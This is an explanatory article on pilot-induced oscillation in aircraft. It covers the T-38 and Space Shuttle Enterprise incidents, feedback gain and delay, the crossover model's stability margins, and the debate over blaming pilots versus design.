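# Pilot-induced oscillation as a precedent for unstable coupling between people and automation

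## What is a pilot-induced oscillation, and why is it not simply pilot error?

A pilot-induced oscillation (PIO) is a sustained or growing swing of an aircraft that results from the pilot's efforts to control it. Typically the nose pitches up and down or the wings rock from side to side, and each correction the pilot makes contributes to the next swing. This can happen when nothing is wrong with either the pilot or the aircraft. Klyde (2022), in *Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Control Surface Rate Limiting*, traces the problem to the Wright brothers' 1903 Flyer, which was so unstable in pitch that the brothers could barely control it. Most pilots have experienced a mild PIO, while severe ones are rare but have destroyed aircraft.

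### The T-38 flight of 26 January 1960

One severe case of pilot-induced oscillation became a standard example because the aircraft, an early version of the T-38 jet trainer, carried instruments that recorded the flight in detail. *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) uses it as a first illustration of the subject. The National Research Council, a US advisory body, produced the report at NASA's request after a run of incidents in new aircraft.

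The T-38's stability augmentation system senses the aircraft's motion and moves the control surfaces to steady it. The system and the aircraft began to oscillate together in pitch, quickly and at small amplitude, while the pilot was applying no force to the stick. He switched the system off, which upset the aircraft, and he used the stick to counter the upset. A new oscillation developed at once, at 1.2 cycles per second (Hz). Within a cycle or so it reached about 5 g either way, one g being the normal pull of gravity, and it then grew to about 8 g either way, close to the aircraft's design limits. The National Research Council committee judged that an event could hardly be more severe without breaking up the aircraft. The oscillation ended when the pilot stopped using the stick to counter the motion.

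The pilot did not contribute to the first vibration, which was small and fast. A large, slower one followed and lasted until he stopped trying to counteract it.

### How a late correction feeds the swing

A pilot and an aircraft form a feedback loop, in which the output affects the next input. The pilot sees that the nose is too high and pushes the stick forward, the aircraft responds, and the pilot sees the new attitude and adjusts again. A practised pilot makes most manoeuvres with separate movements and does not need to correct continuously. The loop becomes tight only when the task demands constant attention to a small error.

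Whether the loop settles depends on its gain and its delay. Gain is how strongly one part of the loop responds to a given input. A pilot who moves the stick two centimetres for each degree of error has twice the gain of one who moves it one centimetre. The aircraft's gain is the amount it pitches for a given stick movement, and the two gains multiply to give their combined effect. Delay is the time between an input and its effect. It comes from the pilot's reaction time, the control system, the actuators that drive the control surfaces, and the aircraft's inertia.

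Engineers usually express this lateness as phase lag, the part of a cycle by which an output trails its input, measured in degrees, with 360 to a full cycle. The same delay produces more phase lag in a faster oscillation. A tenth of a second is about 7 degrees of lag in a slow oscillation of 0.2 Hz, and about 43 degrees at the 1.2 Hz of the T-38. At that frequency, a delay of 0.42 seconds is half a cycle, or 180 degrees.

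The dangerous delay is half a cycle. Suppose a gust lifts the nose by one degree and the pilot pushes to bring it down. If the push took effect at once, it would shrink the error. If it takes effect half a cycle later, the nose has already come back through the horizon and is heading down, so the push drives it further down. The pilot now sees the nose too low and pulls, but the pull also takes effect half a cycle late, when the nose is on its way up. Each time, the pilot corrects in the right direction for the error they see, but the correction adds to the error because the error has reversed by the time it takes effect.

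Whether the swing then dies or grows depends on gain. In a simplified version of this loop, each late correction produces a new error that is a fixed multiple of the one before. If the factor is 0.8, the one-degree error becomes 0.8 degrees, then 0.64, and the motion fades. If it is 1.2, the errors run 1, 1.2, 1.44, 1.73, and the swing more than doubles after two full cycles, which take under two seconds at the T-38's frequency. A factor of exactly one gives a steady oscillation. Klyde, McRuer and Myers (1995) write this condition as a single equation for pilot and aircraft together in *Unified Pilot-Induced Oscillation Theory Volume I*. Real aircraft respond more gradually than this simplified loop, and that gradual response adds lag.

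In *Analysis of Longitudinal Pilot-Induced Oscillation Tendencies of YF-12 Aircraft*, a NASA study of a fast military jet, Smith and Berry wrote that a pilot-induced oscillation (PIO) usually occurs because the pilot times his inputs so that they amplify the aircraft's motion instead of damping it. Klyde defines a PIO by two conditions. Some motion of the aircraft, such as its pitch attitude or rate of turn, must be about 180 degrees, or half a cycle, out of phase with the pilot's control inputs, and the swing must be large enough for the pilot to notice and for the task to suffer.

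The loop also explains why trying harder to correct the error makes the oscillation worse. A pilot who sees the error growing tends to raise his gain by making larger corrections, and the extra gain sustains the oscillation. Letting go of the stick reduces his gain to zero, and an aircraft that is stable by itself then settles, as the T-38 did.

### What a severe oscillation needs

Pilots control the aircraft tightly during every landing, and nearly all landings pass without trouble. The National Research Council committee held that a severe oscillation requires unfavourable aircraft dynamics, a demanding task that calls for high pilot gain, and a trigger that moves the pilot and aircraft from stable control into oscillation.

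The demanding task is often refuelling in the air, or an approach and landing, especially when fuel is low or the weather is bad. The unfavourable dynamics are those of the effective aircraft, which is the aircraft as the pilot experiences it, including its flight control system and actuators. Two common faults are too much lag and a poorly chosen gain. A poor gain can make the aircraft too sluggish or too sensitive, and the National Research Council committee thought excessive sensitivity was the more important problem. Triggers are too varied to list completely, but they include gusts and an autopilot disconnecting while the aircraft is out of trim. In one recorded case, the trigger was the pilot's loose seat, which changed the accelerations the pilot felt.

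According to Klyde and colleagues, the trigger on the T-38 was the failed stability system and the jolt from switching it off. The unfavourable dynamics came partly from a bobweight, a weight in the control linkage that changes the force on the stick as the g load changes. The bobweight made the aircraft respond differently to large stick movements than to small ones, and the pilot did not have time to adapt.

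The T-38 had mechanical controls with hydraulic power behind them. Later cases come mostly from fly-by-wire aircraft, in which a computer turns the pilot's stick movements into electrical commands to the control surfaces. Fly-by-wire lets engineers use software to change how the aircraft responds to the pilot, and it greatly improves weight and performance. It also removes the mechanical connection through which pilots of some older aircraft could feel that a control surface had reached its limit. Almost every fly-by-wire aircraft up to the mid-1990s had at least one episode of this kind during development. The National Research Council committee nevertheless declined to call the technology inherently more prone to them, noting that it was new and that engineers had not yet explored all of its side effects.

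Severe oscillations nearly always fall between 0.2 and 3 Hz, or from one swing every five seconds to three swings per second, though Klyde and colleagues put the upper end at 4 Hz. The aircraft moves more or less as a rigid body towards the lower end, while the bending of the structure and the muscles of the pilot's arm also contribute towards the upper end.

Engineers sort the events by what happens to the dynamics along the way, using a scheme that McRuer (1995), in *Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Human Dynamic Behavior*, proposed and the committee adopted:

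- In Category I the system is essentially linear, so that the aircraft's response stays in proportion to the pilot's input and the fault lies in ordinary lag or gain.
- In Category II a control surface reaches the limit of its speed or its travel, and a speed limit adds lag that was not there a moment earlier.
- In Category III the dynamics of the aircraft or the pilot's own way of controlling change in more complicated ways, for instance because the flight control computer switches mode.

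The T-38 event is Category III. Klyde finds that Category I events are the most common in flight research but the least common in operational flying, and that Category II accounts for most severe events. Category III events are rare and, in his view, always severe.

### The name and the blame

On a quick reading of the T-38 recordings, the pilot seems to be at fault, because nothing dangerous happened until he intervened and the danger ended when he gave up. The National Research Council committee accepted the general point that these events occur only when a pilot is trying to control the aircraft, and that an effective aircraft left to its flight control system will ordinarily stay stable. This is why accident reports so often list pilot error as the cause.

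The committee still thought the verdict of pilot error wrong in most severe cases. It attributed these mainly to deficiencies in the design of the aircraft, above all in the flight control system, and said the aircraft's behaviour misleads the pilot into actions that make matters worse. The pilot's inputs sustain the oscillation, but they are reasonable responses to what the pilot can see and feel. An analyst studying the recordings afterwards can often find a sequence of stick movements that would have avoided the event, but a pilot can seldom find and carry out that sequence in flight. On the T-38, for example, the motion reversed direction every 0.42 seconds.

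The pilot cannot always let go of the controls to stop the oscillation. Close to a runway or behind a tanker, the pilot has to keep some control during the recovery, and the pilot's gain may be too high just when it cannot safely be reduced. The National Research Council committee added that in many severe cases the pilot becomes locked into the behaviour that sustains the oscillation, and often feels quite disconnected from the aircraft.

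For these reasons the committee preferred the term "aircraft-pilot coupling". It wanted to remove the presumption of blame in "pilot-induced" and to have a broader term that included unwanted motions that diverge without oscillating, such as those in the 1993 crash of a JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter. It called the oscillations themselves "pilot-involved oscillations", which kept the initials PIO.

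Klyde and colleagues had considered the same question two years earlier and reached the opposite conclusion. They called a PIO a "joint enterprise" of pilot and aircraft, and agreed that investigators often blame the pilot wrongly. But they thought the replacement names only started new controversies, while the old one had a history and was widely accepted. Klyde was still using the old name in 2022. The disagreement is about words, since both sides hold that a pilot's untoward actions are seldom the cause of a severe event.

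As a claim about causes, "design fault" is open to the same objection as "pilot error". A closed-loop oscillation needs both the pilot and the aircraft, and removing either one ends it. The better case for the committee's view is practical. Engineers can change an aircraft's lag and gain, whereas nobody can do much about human reaction time, and Klyde and colleagues point out that the aircraft's dynamics are also easier to measure than the pilot's behaviour. Redesign also has a good record. The National Research Council committee found that although fly-by-wire technology had brought new problems, it had amply shown its value in correcting them.

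The word "majority" deserves some caution because the well-documented cases come largely from new designs flown by test pilots, where one would expect design faults to dominate. Test aircraft carry elaborate recorders, which are routinely removed when the type enters service. When the National Research Council committee wrote, no rule required PIOs to be reported, and line pilots, who fly an aircraft in everyday service, often blamed a PIO on their own lack of skill. The committee suspected that this kept many events out of the safety reports. It also accepted that some events are properly called pilot error, specifically those in which the pilot controls the aircraft in a way unsuited to the task.

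### Oscillations that practice cures

Mild oscillations are common, and many of them do come from the pilot. A pilot who hasn't yet learned how an aircraft responds to the stick may briefly use too much gain and set off a small oscillation. During tests of the Saab J-35, a Swedish fighter, in 1960, there were 15 such incidents, and in 7 of them the pilot was flying the type for the first time. Releasing the stick is the immediate remedy, though the National Research Council committee describes practice as the lasting one. Novice helicopter pilots have a similar difficulty when they try to hover by controlling the helicopter's position directly. They have to learn to control its tilt and let the position follow.

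Klyde would not count every oscillation a pilot causes as a PIO. A student who balloons up and down once or twice on the way to the runway is overcontrolling in an ordinary way, and the motion poses no threat. Klyde calls an oscillation a real PIO only when the pilot has to drop the original task and respond to the motion, rather than producing the motion as a side effect of working hard at the task. The two can look identical in recorded data, so only the pilot can say which it was, which makes the distinction hard to apply after a fatal accident.

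Practice also helps distinguish the causes of these oscillations. An oscillation caused by unfamiliarity disappears as the pilot learns the aircraft, but one caused by excessive lag or too narrow a range of usable gain does not, and it can affect even a very experienced pilot when the task suddenly becomes harder. The National Research Council committee classed both excessive lag and too narrow a gain range as design flaws that manufacturers should eliminate.

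### A comparable loop on the ground

Robots may give rise to a similar feedback loop. In trust-based autonomy allocation, a robot estimates how far its operator trusts it and raises or lowers its own autonomy accordingly. Trust here means the operator's expectation that the robot will perform. It differs from reliance, which is the act of leaving a task to the robot, since a busy operator may rely on a robot that he does not much trust. When the robot's estimate of trust falls, it might hand back part of the work. This changes the operator's experience of the robot, which in turn changes the trust on which the next adjustment depends. The output therefore returns to the input, as it does for a pilot watching the aircraft's nose. This similarity does not establish that the loop has the gain and lag to oscillate.

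## How can a skilled pilot's adaptation bring the loop close to instability?

A pilot changes both his gain and his lag to suit the aircraft. McRuer and Krendel (1974), in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, quote a report from before the Second World War that called a mathematical study of controlled flight almost impossible, because a pilot who had found the best way to fly one machine would change his methods, perhaps unconsciously, for the next.

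Pilots adapt their control methods so consistently that pilot and aircraft together respond in much the same way from one aircraft to another. Engineers can therefore calculate how much more gain or delay the combination can tolerate before becoming unstable. For a skilled pilot in a demanding task, the limit is about 50% more gain or roughly 0.15 seconds of added delay.

### How experimenters measured the pilot

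Arnold Tustin, an electrical engineer, made the first measurements of this kind in England during the war, on people steering a power-driven gun. The standard experiment since then has been the compensatory tracking task, in which an operator uses a stick to keep a moving mark on a fixed line on a screen. The distance between the mark and the line is the error, the difference between an unpredictable target signal and the output of a simulated machine. Because the screen shows only the error, the operator cannot tell whether the target or his own last correction moved the mark, and he can only react.

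The experimenters then change how the machine responds to the stick. In a position machine, the stick sets the output directly. In a rate machine, it sets how fast the output moves, which is roughly how a heavily stabilised aircraft responds in pitch. In an acceleration machine, it sets how fast that speed changes, as when an astronaut turns a spacecraft with its dampers off.

McRuer and Krendel show recordings of a professional instructor pilot on several of these machines. With the rate machine, his stick movements were almost a scaled copy of the error, delayed by 0.14 seconds. With the acceleration machine, his movements looked nothing like the error. He responded mainly to how fast the error was changing, which amounts to anticipating it, and his delay rose to 0.43 seconds. Another, less trained operator, using the position machine, moved the stick in proportion to the error accumulated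 over time, with a delay of 0.18 seconds.

Each strategy compensates for how the machine responds to the stick. A rate machine integrates the stick input, adding it up over time, so the pilot can simply respond in proportion to the error. A position machine does not integrate, so the pilot integrates the error instead. An acceleration machine integrates twice, and the pilot cancels one integration by responding to the error's rate of change. In all three cases, the error passes through a delay and one integration on its way to the output.

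Researchers have also compared stick movement with error at each frequency, which gives stronger evidence than matching recordings of one or two people by eye. McRuer and Krendel list nineteen sets of such experiments, with controls ranging from a handwheel to rudder pedals. The results of the more recent experiments agreed closely. Some of the stick movement never fits the pattern. Engineers call this random-looking remainder the remnant and treat it as noise that the pilot adds to the loop.

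### The crossover model and its stability limit

The pattern has a compact mathematical form, the crossover model:

L(jω) = ωc · exp(−jωτ) / (jω)

Here L is the combined response of pilot and aircraft to an error that swings at frequency ω. Frequencies are in radians per second, and one cycle per second is about 6.3 rad/s. The effective time delay, τ, includes the pilot's reaction time and the faster lags of the aircraft. The crossover frequency, ωc, is the frequency at which the gain around the loop equals one, and it measures how tightly the pilot is controlling. The j in the denominator represents a lag of a quarter of a cycle.

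The model holds only near the crossover frequency, which is the region that determines stability. At much lower frequencies the loop gain is large and the output follows the target, while at much higher ones the gain is so small that feedback has little effect. A trained pilot arrives at this form by practice, and the National Research Council's *Simulation and Analysis of the Pilot-Vehicle System* (1997) notes that engineers who design automatic controllers aim for it too.

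The stability limit follows in a few steps. The gain of the loop at frequency ω is ωc/ω, so it falls as the frequency rises and equals one at ωc. The lag is 90 degrees from the integration plus ωτ from the delay. The loop feeds its own swing when the total lag reaches 180 degrees and the gain at that frequency is at least one. Since the integration supplies the first 90 degrees, the delay has to supply only the other 90, which is π/2 radians:

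ωu · τ = π/2, and so ωu = π/(2τ)

The loop is stable as long as ωc stays below ωu. In the previous section's simplified loop, where the aircraft responded immediately, a delay of half a cycle was dangerous. When the aircraft integrates the pilot's input, a delay of only a quarter of a cycle is dangerous.

With an effective delay of 0.3 seconds, the loop reaches its stability limit at a crossover frequency of 1.571/0.3, or 5.2 rad/s, a little under one cycle per second. If the pilot works at a crossover frequency of 3.5 rad/s, the gain margin is 5.2/3.5, or 1.5, so a 50 per cent rise in gain, from the pilot or the aircraft, brings the loop to that limit. At 3.5 rad/s, the delay contributes 3.5 × 0.3 = 1.05 radians of phase lag, or 60 degrees. The integration adds 90 degrees, for a total of 150, which leaves a phase margin of 30 degrees before the lag reaches 180.

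An extra delay of 0.15 seconds raises the effective delay to 0.45 seconds and lowers the stability limit to 3.5 rad/s, where the pilot is already working. This uses up both margins, so the loop oscillates steadily, once every 1.8 seconds, even though the pilot has done nothing different.

These values are realistic. McRuer and Krendel give measured crossover frequencies and delays for a rate machine and an acceleration machine, from which margins can be calculated with the same formulas.

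| | Crossover frequency | Effective delay | Stability limit | Gain margin | Phase margin | Extra delay to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate machine, measured | 4.75 rad/s | 0.18 s | 8.7 rad/s | 1.8 | 41° | 0.15 s |
| Acceleration machine, measured | 3.25 rad/s | 0.33 s | 4.8 rad/s | 1.5 | 29° | 0.15 s |
| Worked example | 3.5 rad/s | 0.30 s | 5.2 rad/s | 1.5 | 30° | 0.15 s |

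A refined version of the model includes low-frequency lag that the simple version omits, which reduces the phase margin for the acceleration machine to about 23 degrees. The National Research Council's *Details of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Examples* (1997) gives similar figures for a pilot tracking at high gain, with a gain margin of about 1.5 and a phase margin of perhaps 25 degrees.

Experimenters can also find the limit by pushing the operator past it. In the critical task, the machine is unstable, so the mark runs away from the line if nobody acts. The experimenter steadily increases the instability until the operator loses control. The operator has so little choice of strategy that the point of failure depends almost entirely on their effective delay, so experimenters can use it to measure that delay. Laboratories have used this method to study the effects of heat, noise, alcohol and fatigue.

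### Why precision uses up the margin

A pilot tracks more precisely by raising the crossover frequency, ωc. McRuer and Krendel derive a rule of thumb for targets that move slowly compared with the loop: the typical error is inversely proportional to ωc. The gain margin, π/(2τωc), is also inversely proportional to ωc, so if the delay τ is fixed, halving the error halves the gain margin.

In the worked example, the target swings at 1 rad/s, or about once every six seconds. A relaxed pilot with a crossover frequency of 1.75 rad/s has an error 57 per cent as large as the target's swing, a gain margin of 3 and a phase margin of 60 degrees. When he doubles the crossover frequency to 3.5 rad/s, the error falls to 30 per cent of the swing, but both margins halve. Practice raises the crossover frequency, which reduces the margins, but it also shortens the pilot's delay, which restores some of the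 loss.

The size of the pilot's tracking error is a poor guide to how much stability margin remains. If the crossover frequency stays at 3.5 rad/s while the delay grows from 0.3 to 0.45 seconds, the phase margin falls from 30 degrees to zero and the loop is on the point of oscillating. Yet by the crossover model, the error on the slow target rises only from 30 to 31 per cent.

A thin stability margin shows in how slowly the loop settles after a disturbance. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the swing that follows a bump shrinks to a tenth of its size in about 2.4 seconds. With a delay of 0.4 seconds that takes about 11 seconds, and with 0.45 seconds the swing does not shrink at all. The remnant disturbs the loop all the time, so a thin margin should also show as a ripple in the output. McRuer and Krendel point out such a ripple in the recordings from the acceleration machine, an almost periodic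 motion that was absent from the target, and attribute such motions to a loop with high gain and low phase margin. Both signs are easy to mistake for ordinary roughness, particularly in turbulence.

McRuer and Krendel found that the phase margin shrinks as the target's movements become slower, and they concluded that it averages about zero when the target is still. This is mostly because a fast target makes the operator tense his arm muscles, which shortens the delay, while a slow one lets him relax. Their method needs a moving target, so they inferred the zero margin partly from the observation that small signals keep circulating in the loop for as long as the operator is actively controlling. The remnant could produce such signals in a stable loop too, so the zero is less certain than the trend towards it.

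Adaptation also burdens the pilot. McRuer and Krendel list stress from the workload, concentration, and a reduced ability to cope with the unexpected. The reduced ability to cope matters most here, because a pilot who is already anticipating hard to make up for a sluggish aircraft has less capacity left to compensate when it becomes more sluggish. Some of the strain shows in how pilots rate an aircraft, and the National Research Council committee counts higher workload and a sense that the aircraft is unpredictable among the early signs of trouble.

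Pilots can adapt cautiously, giving up precision to preserve stability margin. In *Objective evaluation of human manual control adaptation boundaries using a cybernetic approach* (Lu, 2018), people performed a tracking task with a simulated aircraft whose pitch response was disturbed by increasing amounts near 3 rad/s. As the disturbance grew, they lowered their gain and moved the stick less, and their tracking became worse. The table shows the same adjustment for the acceleration machine, with a longer delay and a lower crossover frequency. But these people had time to adapt to a machine that stayed the same throughout the run. A pilot whose aircraft gains lag in the middle of a landing has to notice the change and respond within a few oscillations.

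Noticing a change in the aircraft may be the harder part. In another of Lu's experiments, participants rated how noticeable each change in the simulated aircraft was. Their ratings were inaccurate and varied from person to person, and Lu stopped using them. Lu also simulated 505 variants of the machine to work out how large a change could be before tracking or control behaviour shifted by a set amount. The tolerance was smallest around 3 rad/s, near crossover, which is where the crossover model would predict it. However, the experiment that checked these limits was run at 1 rad/s, so the evidence for the smallest tolerance comes mainly from simulation.

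### Two aircraft compared in flight

Flight tests of two aircraft configurations that differed mainly in lag at high frequencies provide a check on this reasoning. The National Research Council committee used the two configurations to illustrate what makes an aircraft prone to oscillation. They appear to come from Bjorkman's (1986) US Air Force thesis, *Flight Test Evaluation of Techniques to Predict Longitudinal Pilot Induced Oscillations*. For that thesis, test pilots flew 18 configurations through the final flare of a landing in the NT-33A, a jet whose computer can make it respond like other aircraft.

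The committee calculated how each configuration would behave with a pilot who moves the stick in proportion to the pitch error and adds no delay. The low-lag configuration remained stable up to 6.17 rad/s, and the high-lag one remained stable only up to 3.54 rad/s. The committee estimated that a pilot could achieve 1.75 times better precision with the low-lag configuration. The basic pitching motion had the same natural frequency in both, which makes it easier to attribute the difference to the lag.

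The pilots rated the configurations on two scales. The Cooper-Harper scale measures how well an aircraft handles in a given task, from 1 (excellent) to 10 (the pilot will lose control during some part of the task). Ratings up to 3 mean that the aircraft needs no improvement, ratings from 4 to 6 mean that it has deficiencies that deserve correction, and ratings from 7 to 9 mean that it has major deficiencies. The PIO rating scale runs from 1 to 6 and covers only unwanted motions. At 1 the aircraft has no tendency towards them. At 2 and 3 the pilot can prevent or stop them, though at 3 only with considerable effort or some loss of performance. At 4, oscillations develop when the pilot manoeuvres abruptly or controls tightly, and he must reduce his gain or abandon the task to recover. At 5 and 6 the oscillations grow, and he must release or freeze the stick.

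| | Low-lag configuration | High-lag configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Stability limit with a pure-gain pilot | 6.17 rad/s | 3.54 rad/s |
| Frequency at which 45° of phase margin remains | 3.03 rad/s | 2.14 rad/s |
| Cooper-Harper ratings | 2, 2, 3 | 8, 10, 8 |
| PIO ratings | 1, 1, 1 | 4, 4, 4 |

The high-lag configuration oscillated several times during the tests. Each configuration received only three ratings, but the two sets of ratings are far apart on both scales.

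The usable range of gain explains the ratings better than the stability limit alone. A pilot needs a minimum gain to influence the aircraft's pitching meaningfully, and the stability limit sets a maximum. In the high-lag configuration, the maximum was only about twice the minimum. The National Research Council committee concluded from several severe cases that the maximum should be at least about three times the minimum. The committee called excessive lag the most important factor in oscillations of this linear kind, because lag restricts both the range of gain and the attainable crossover frequency. Engineers have built design criteria on such measures.

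Both configurations would have been stable if the pilot had controlled them gently enough. But a landing flare requires tighter control, and in the high-lag configuration the gain needed for it was too close to the gain at which the loop oscillates.

### How a pilot's control changes during an oscillation

Tracking an error, as in the experiments above, is only one way to control an aircraft. McRuer and Krendel place it at one end of a range from pure reaction to pure anticipation.

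- In compensatory control the pilot reacts to the error alone, and the full delay counts.
- In pursuit control he sees the target and his own aircraft separately, as when he follows a visible runway centreline, and can start to respond to the target's movement before it becomes an error.
- In precognitive control he knows the manoeuvre so well that he makes a practised sequence of movements without waiting for feedback.

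Pilots combine these kinds of control. After a sudden large change, for instance, a pilot may make one practised movement that removes most of the error and then track what is left. Pursuit and precognitive control rely less on feedback, so a delay in the feedback does less harm. An unexpected upset removes much of this advantage because the pilot has neither anticipated it nor rehearsed a response, and must go back to reacting to an error.

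A fourth pattern, synchronous control, appears once an oscillation is under way. A regular swing is predictable, so the pilot can anticipate the next peak and move with it instead of waiting for an error and reacting. According to the National Research Council committee, a pilot entering an oscillation usually begins with compensatory control and may change to synchronous control as the swing fully develops. The recordings support this, because in many severe cases the stick moves nearly in step with the aircraft. Gibson, an engineer quoted by the committee, found that the stick reverses when the aircraft's attitude peaks. He also found that a conventional stick moves in a smooth wave, while one with very short travel moves more like a switch flicking between two positions.

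For this reason, a pure-gain model, which represents the pilot as a single number with no delay, fits a fully developed oscillation better than the crossover model does. The analyst finds the frequency at which the aircraft's attitude lags the stick by 180 degrees and sets the pilot's gain to the value that just sustains an oscillation there. The National Research Council committee considered this by far the simplest pilot model and the most valuable for understanding developed oscillations.

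The pure-gain model partly builds in the committee's verdict against the design, because it assigns all the lag to the aircraft. When the pilot's own delay disappears, the loop loses much of its lag and should become more stable. An oscillation that continues anyway needs either a much higher gain from the pilot or a large lag in the aircraft. The analyst chooses the gain that produces an oscillation, so the model gives the frequency of any oscillation but not how likely a pilot is to use that gain.

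### What the models leave out

The crossover model describes a pilot who has settled into a steady task, and the pure-gain model describes one who is already in an oscillation. Neither describes how the pilot gets from the first state to the second. The National Research Council committee wrote in 1997 that nobody had recorded the transition into a severe oscillation in enough detail to understand it fully. Klyde and colleagues thought these oscillations were hard to predict because the pilot adapts.

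The classic measurements also come from favourable conditions. McRuer and Krendel say their operators were well trained, highly motivated and fully attentive, so that the crossover frequencies are about as high, and the delays about as short, as one can expect. A tired or distracted pilot has a longer delay and reaches the stability limit at a lower gain.

More recent work has tried to model the adaptation itself. In *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model*, Tohidi and Yildiz (2020) simulate a pilot who does not know how the machine responds. The model compares the machine's actual motion with the motion an ideal crossover loop would produce, and it keeps adjusting its own gains to reduce the difference. Tohidi and Yildiz prove that the difference shrinks to zero if the pilot's delay is constant, known and short enough.

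Tohidi and Yildiz tested the model against eleven students, who tracked a target on a laptop with a joystick. At 70 seconds the simulated machine changed, suddenly in some runs and gradually in others. In the main case its gain rose by 50 per cent and its response took longer to settle. With the model in control, the output almost always stayed within the range of the students' outputs and close to their average. They repeated the comparison with simpler and more complex machines, and in all six cases they found no statistically significant difference between the model and the students.

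That test is weaker than it sounds because it averages the signed difference between model and student over the whole run. A model that swung too far up and then equally too far down would score close to zero, although this is the mismatch that matters for studying oscillations. The visual comparison is better evidence, but the band between the highest and lowest of eleven students can be wide.

The ideal loop in this study is close to instability. Tohidi and Yildiz took a crossover frequency of 4.5 rad/s from the older tracking data and a delay of 0.3 seconds from their own students. By the formulas above, that leaves a gain margin of 1.16 and a phase margin of 13 degrees. If a simulated pilot had settled into that loop and failed to adapt, the loop would have become unstable when the machine's gain rose by half. The experiment therefore depends on quick adaptation, and the students, who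 had nothing at stake, evidently adapted quickly enough.

Crossover-type models assume a control system that stays the same, but *An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay* (2022) pairs an adaptive pilot with a controller that also adapts. *Human as an Actuator Dynamic Model Identification* (2026) fits a pilot model to the vehicle's response instead of the recorded stick commands used in earlier work, on the grounds that a pilot is trying to reach an altitude, not reproduce a particular stick movement. In the paper's example, the fitted model brings the vehicle to its goal. This method may be a drawback for studying oscillations, because a vehicle smooths out fast stick movements, and two pilots could therefore produce similar flight paths even if one worked the control surfaces much harder.

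The abstract of *PIO and Handling Qualities Prediction Using the USAFTPS Bjorkman PIO Data Set* (2024) proposes an explanation for why pilots rated the same aircraft differently in Bjorkman's flights. Its hypothesis is that what matters after an abrupt stick movement is how long the resulting swing stays large enough to interfere with the task. That time depends on the product of the swing's frequency and its damping (how much it shrinks with each cycle), rather than on either alone. In the worked example, an extra delay of only a tenth of a second increased the time from 2.4 to 11 seconds. Two pilots could then honestly rate the same aircraft differently because only one of them moved the stick abruptly enough to start a swing.

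## What happened on the Space Shuttle's fifth free flight?

On 26 October 1977 the Space Shuttle orbiter Enterprise glided to a concrete runway at Edwards Air Force Base in California. It oscillated in pitch during the last seconds of the approach, skipped off the runway, and oscillated in roll before it came down again. NASA had full recordings of the flight and commissioned several analyses of them over the next few years. It also ran experiments that varied the delay in the control system and the difficulty of the landing.

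### Four landings on a lakebed

Enterprise was used to test the end of a shuttle mission, when the orbiter lands as a heavy glider and cannot make a second attempt. It never went into space. A modified Boeing 747 carried it up and released it. Its controls were digital fly-by-wire, and the pilot used a small hand controller to command the pitch rate. The pitch attitude therefore responded roughly like the rate machine in a tracking experiment, where the position of the stick sets how fast the output changes.

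NASA's *Space Shuttle Orbiter Approach and Landing Test Final Evaluation Report* (1978) describes five free flights between August and October. The first four ended on a dry lakebed, which left room for error. On the first flight, the orbiter touched down about 1.7 km beyond the intended point. The crews liked the handling, and Smith (1981), in *Analysis of a Longitudinal Pilot-Induced Oscillation*, gives pitch control on these flights a good Cooper-Harper rating of about 2.

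NASA removed the orbiter's streamlined tail cone for both the fourth and fifth flights, so it descended much more steeply than it had with the cone on. Both times, it came in too fast and too high and was going to land long. The fourth flight's crew, Joe Engle and Richard Truly, wrote that they had resisted the desire to force the orbiter down onto the stripe marking the touchdown point. It landed about 155 metres past the stripe, and they noticed no tendency to oscillate.

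In *Analyses of Shuttle Orbiter Approach and Landing Conditions*, an independent study for NASA, Teper, DiMarco and colleagues (1981) found that recordings of the fourth flight also showed clear pitch oscillations just before touchdown, though they were smaller and shorter than those on the fifth. An earlier analysis of the shuttle's aerodynamics had predicted that it would be prone to oscillate in pitch.

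### The landing on concrete

Fred Haise commanded the fifth flight, and Gordon Fullerton was the pilot. They were to touch down 1,520 metres past the start of the runway at 185 knots (about 340 km/h), plus or minus 5 knots.

The orbiter drifted above its glide path by as much as 120 metres. Haise lowered the nose and opened the speed brakes, the two halves of a split rudder. He reached the runway at the right height but 20 knots too fast, so he opened the speed brakes again, which the plan did not call for at that stage. He expected the orbiter to be slow at the touchdown point, but it was still travelling at about 200 knots within 150 metres of that point, and it seemed to hang about a metre above the runway. He pushed the stick forward to put it down, apparently without effect.

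For the last eight seconds before touchdown, Haise's corrections to the rate of descent caused an oscillation in pitch. Smith found from the recordings that the hand controller swung about 20 degrees from peak to peak, at 3 to 3.5 rad/s, or roughly once every two seconds. This drove the control surfaces to the highest speed the software allowed for pitch.

Neither man noticed the oscillation. Haise thought he was making small movements, but the recordings show that he was using up to half of the stick's travel. As far as the crew could tell, they were landing long and trying to get the orbiter down.

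Enterprise touched down gently with its wings level, about 300 metres past the planned point, then skipped back into the air and rolled to the right. Haise moved the stick to level the wings, and the orbiter began to rock from side to side. This time he could tell that something was wrong, because his roll commands were abnormally large and the response was lagging behind them. After a cue from Fullerton, he stopped making the large inputs, and the rolling quickly died away. The second touchdown came six seconds after the first and was firmer. The left wheels lifted briefly, and the orbiter then came to a normal stop.

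Frank Hughes, the flight planner for the tests, recalled in an oral history that Fullerton's cue was "Get off the stick"; Carney quotes him in *This Space Available*. The exact words are uncertain because Hughes misremembered which flight it was and placed the oscillation just after separation from the 747. The crew's report confirms that there was a cue and that the oscillation stopped when Haise stopped making the control inputs that sustained it.

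| | Pitch oscillation | Roll oscillation |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Last 8 seconds before first touchdown | 4 seconds after first touchdown |
| Frequency | 0.5 to 0.6 Hz | 0.6 Hz |
| Change in attitude | Within 1° either way | About 5° either way |
| Peak rate of turn | About 3° per second | 15° per second |
| Crew's awareness at the time | Neither man noticed | Haise noticed the lag and his large inputs |

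### Why pitch inputs blocked roll control

The orbiter controlled both pitch and roll with its elevons, which were flaps along the trailing edge of each wing. Moving the left and right elevons together pitched the nose, and moving them in opposite directions rolled the orbiter. Each elevon's movement was the sum of a pitch command and a roll command.

The hydraulic system's fluid supply limited how fast it could move the elevons. The designers therefore put a limit in the software. When pitch and roll commands together required more speed than was available, the software gave priority to pitch, with a limit of 20 degrees per second. If pitch commands used all the available speed, none was left for roll.

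Smith read an average elevon swing of 15 degrees, peak to peak, from the recordings. A smooth swing of that size at 3.4 rad/s would need a peak speed of about 25 degrees per second. So at the runway the elevons were moving at their maximum speed for much of the time, and the computer ignored some of the roll commands.

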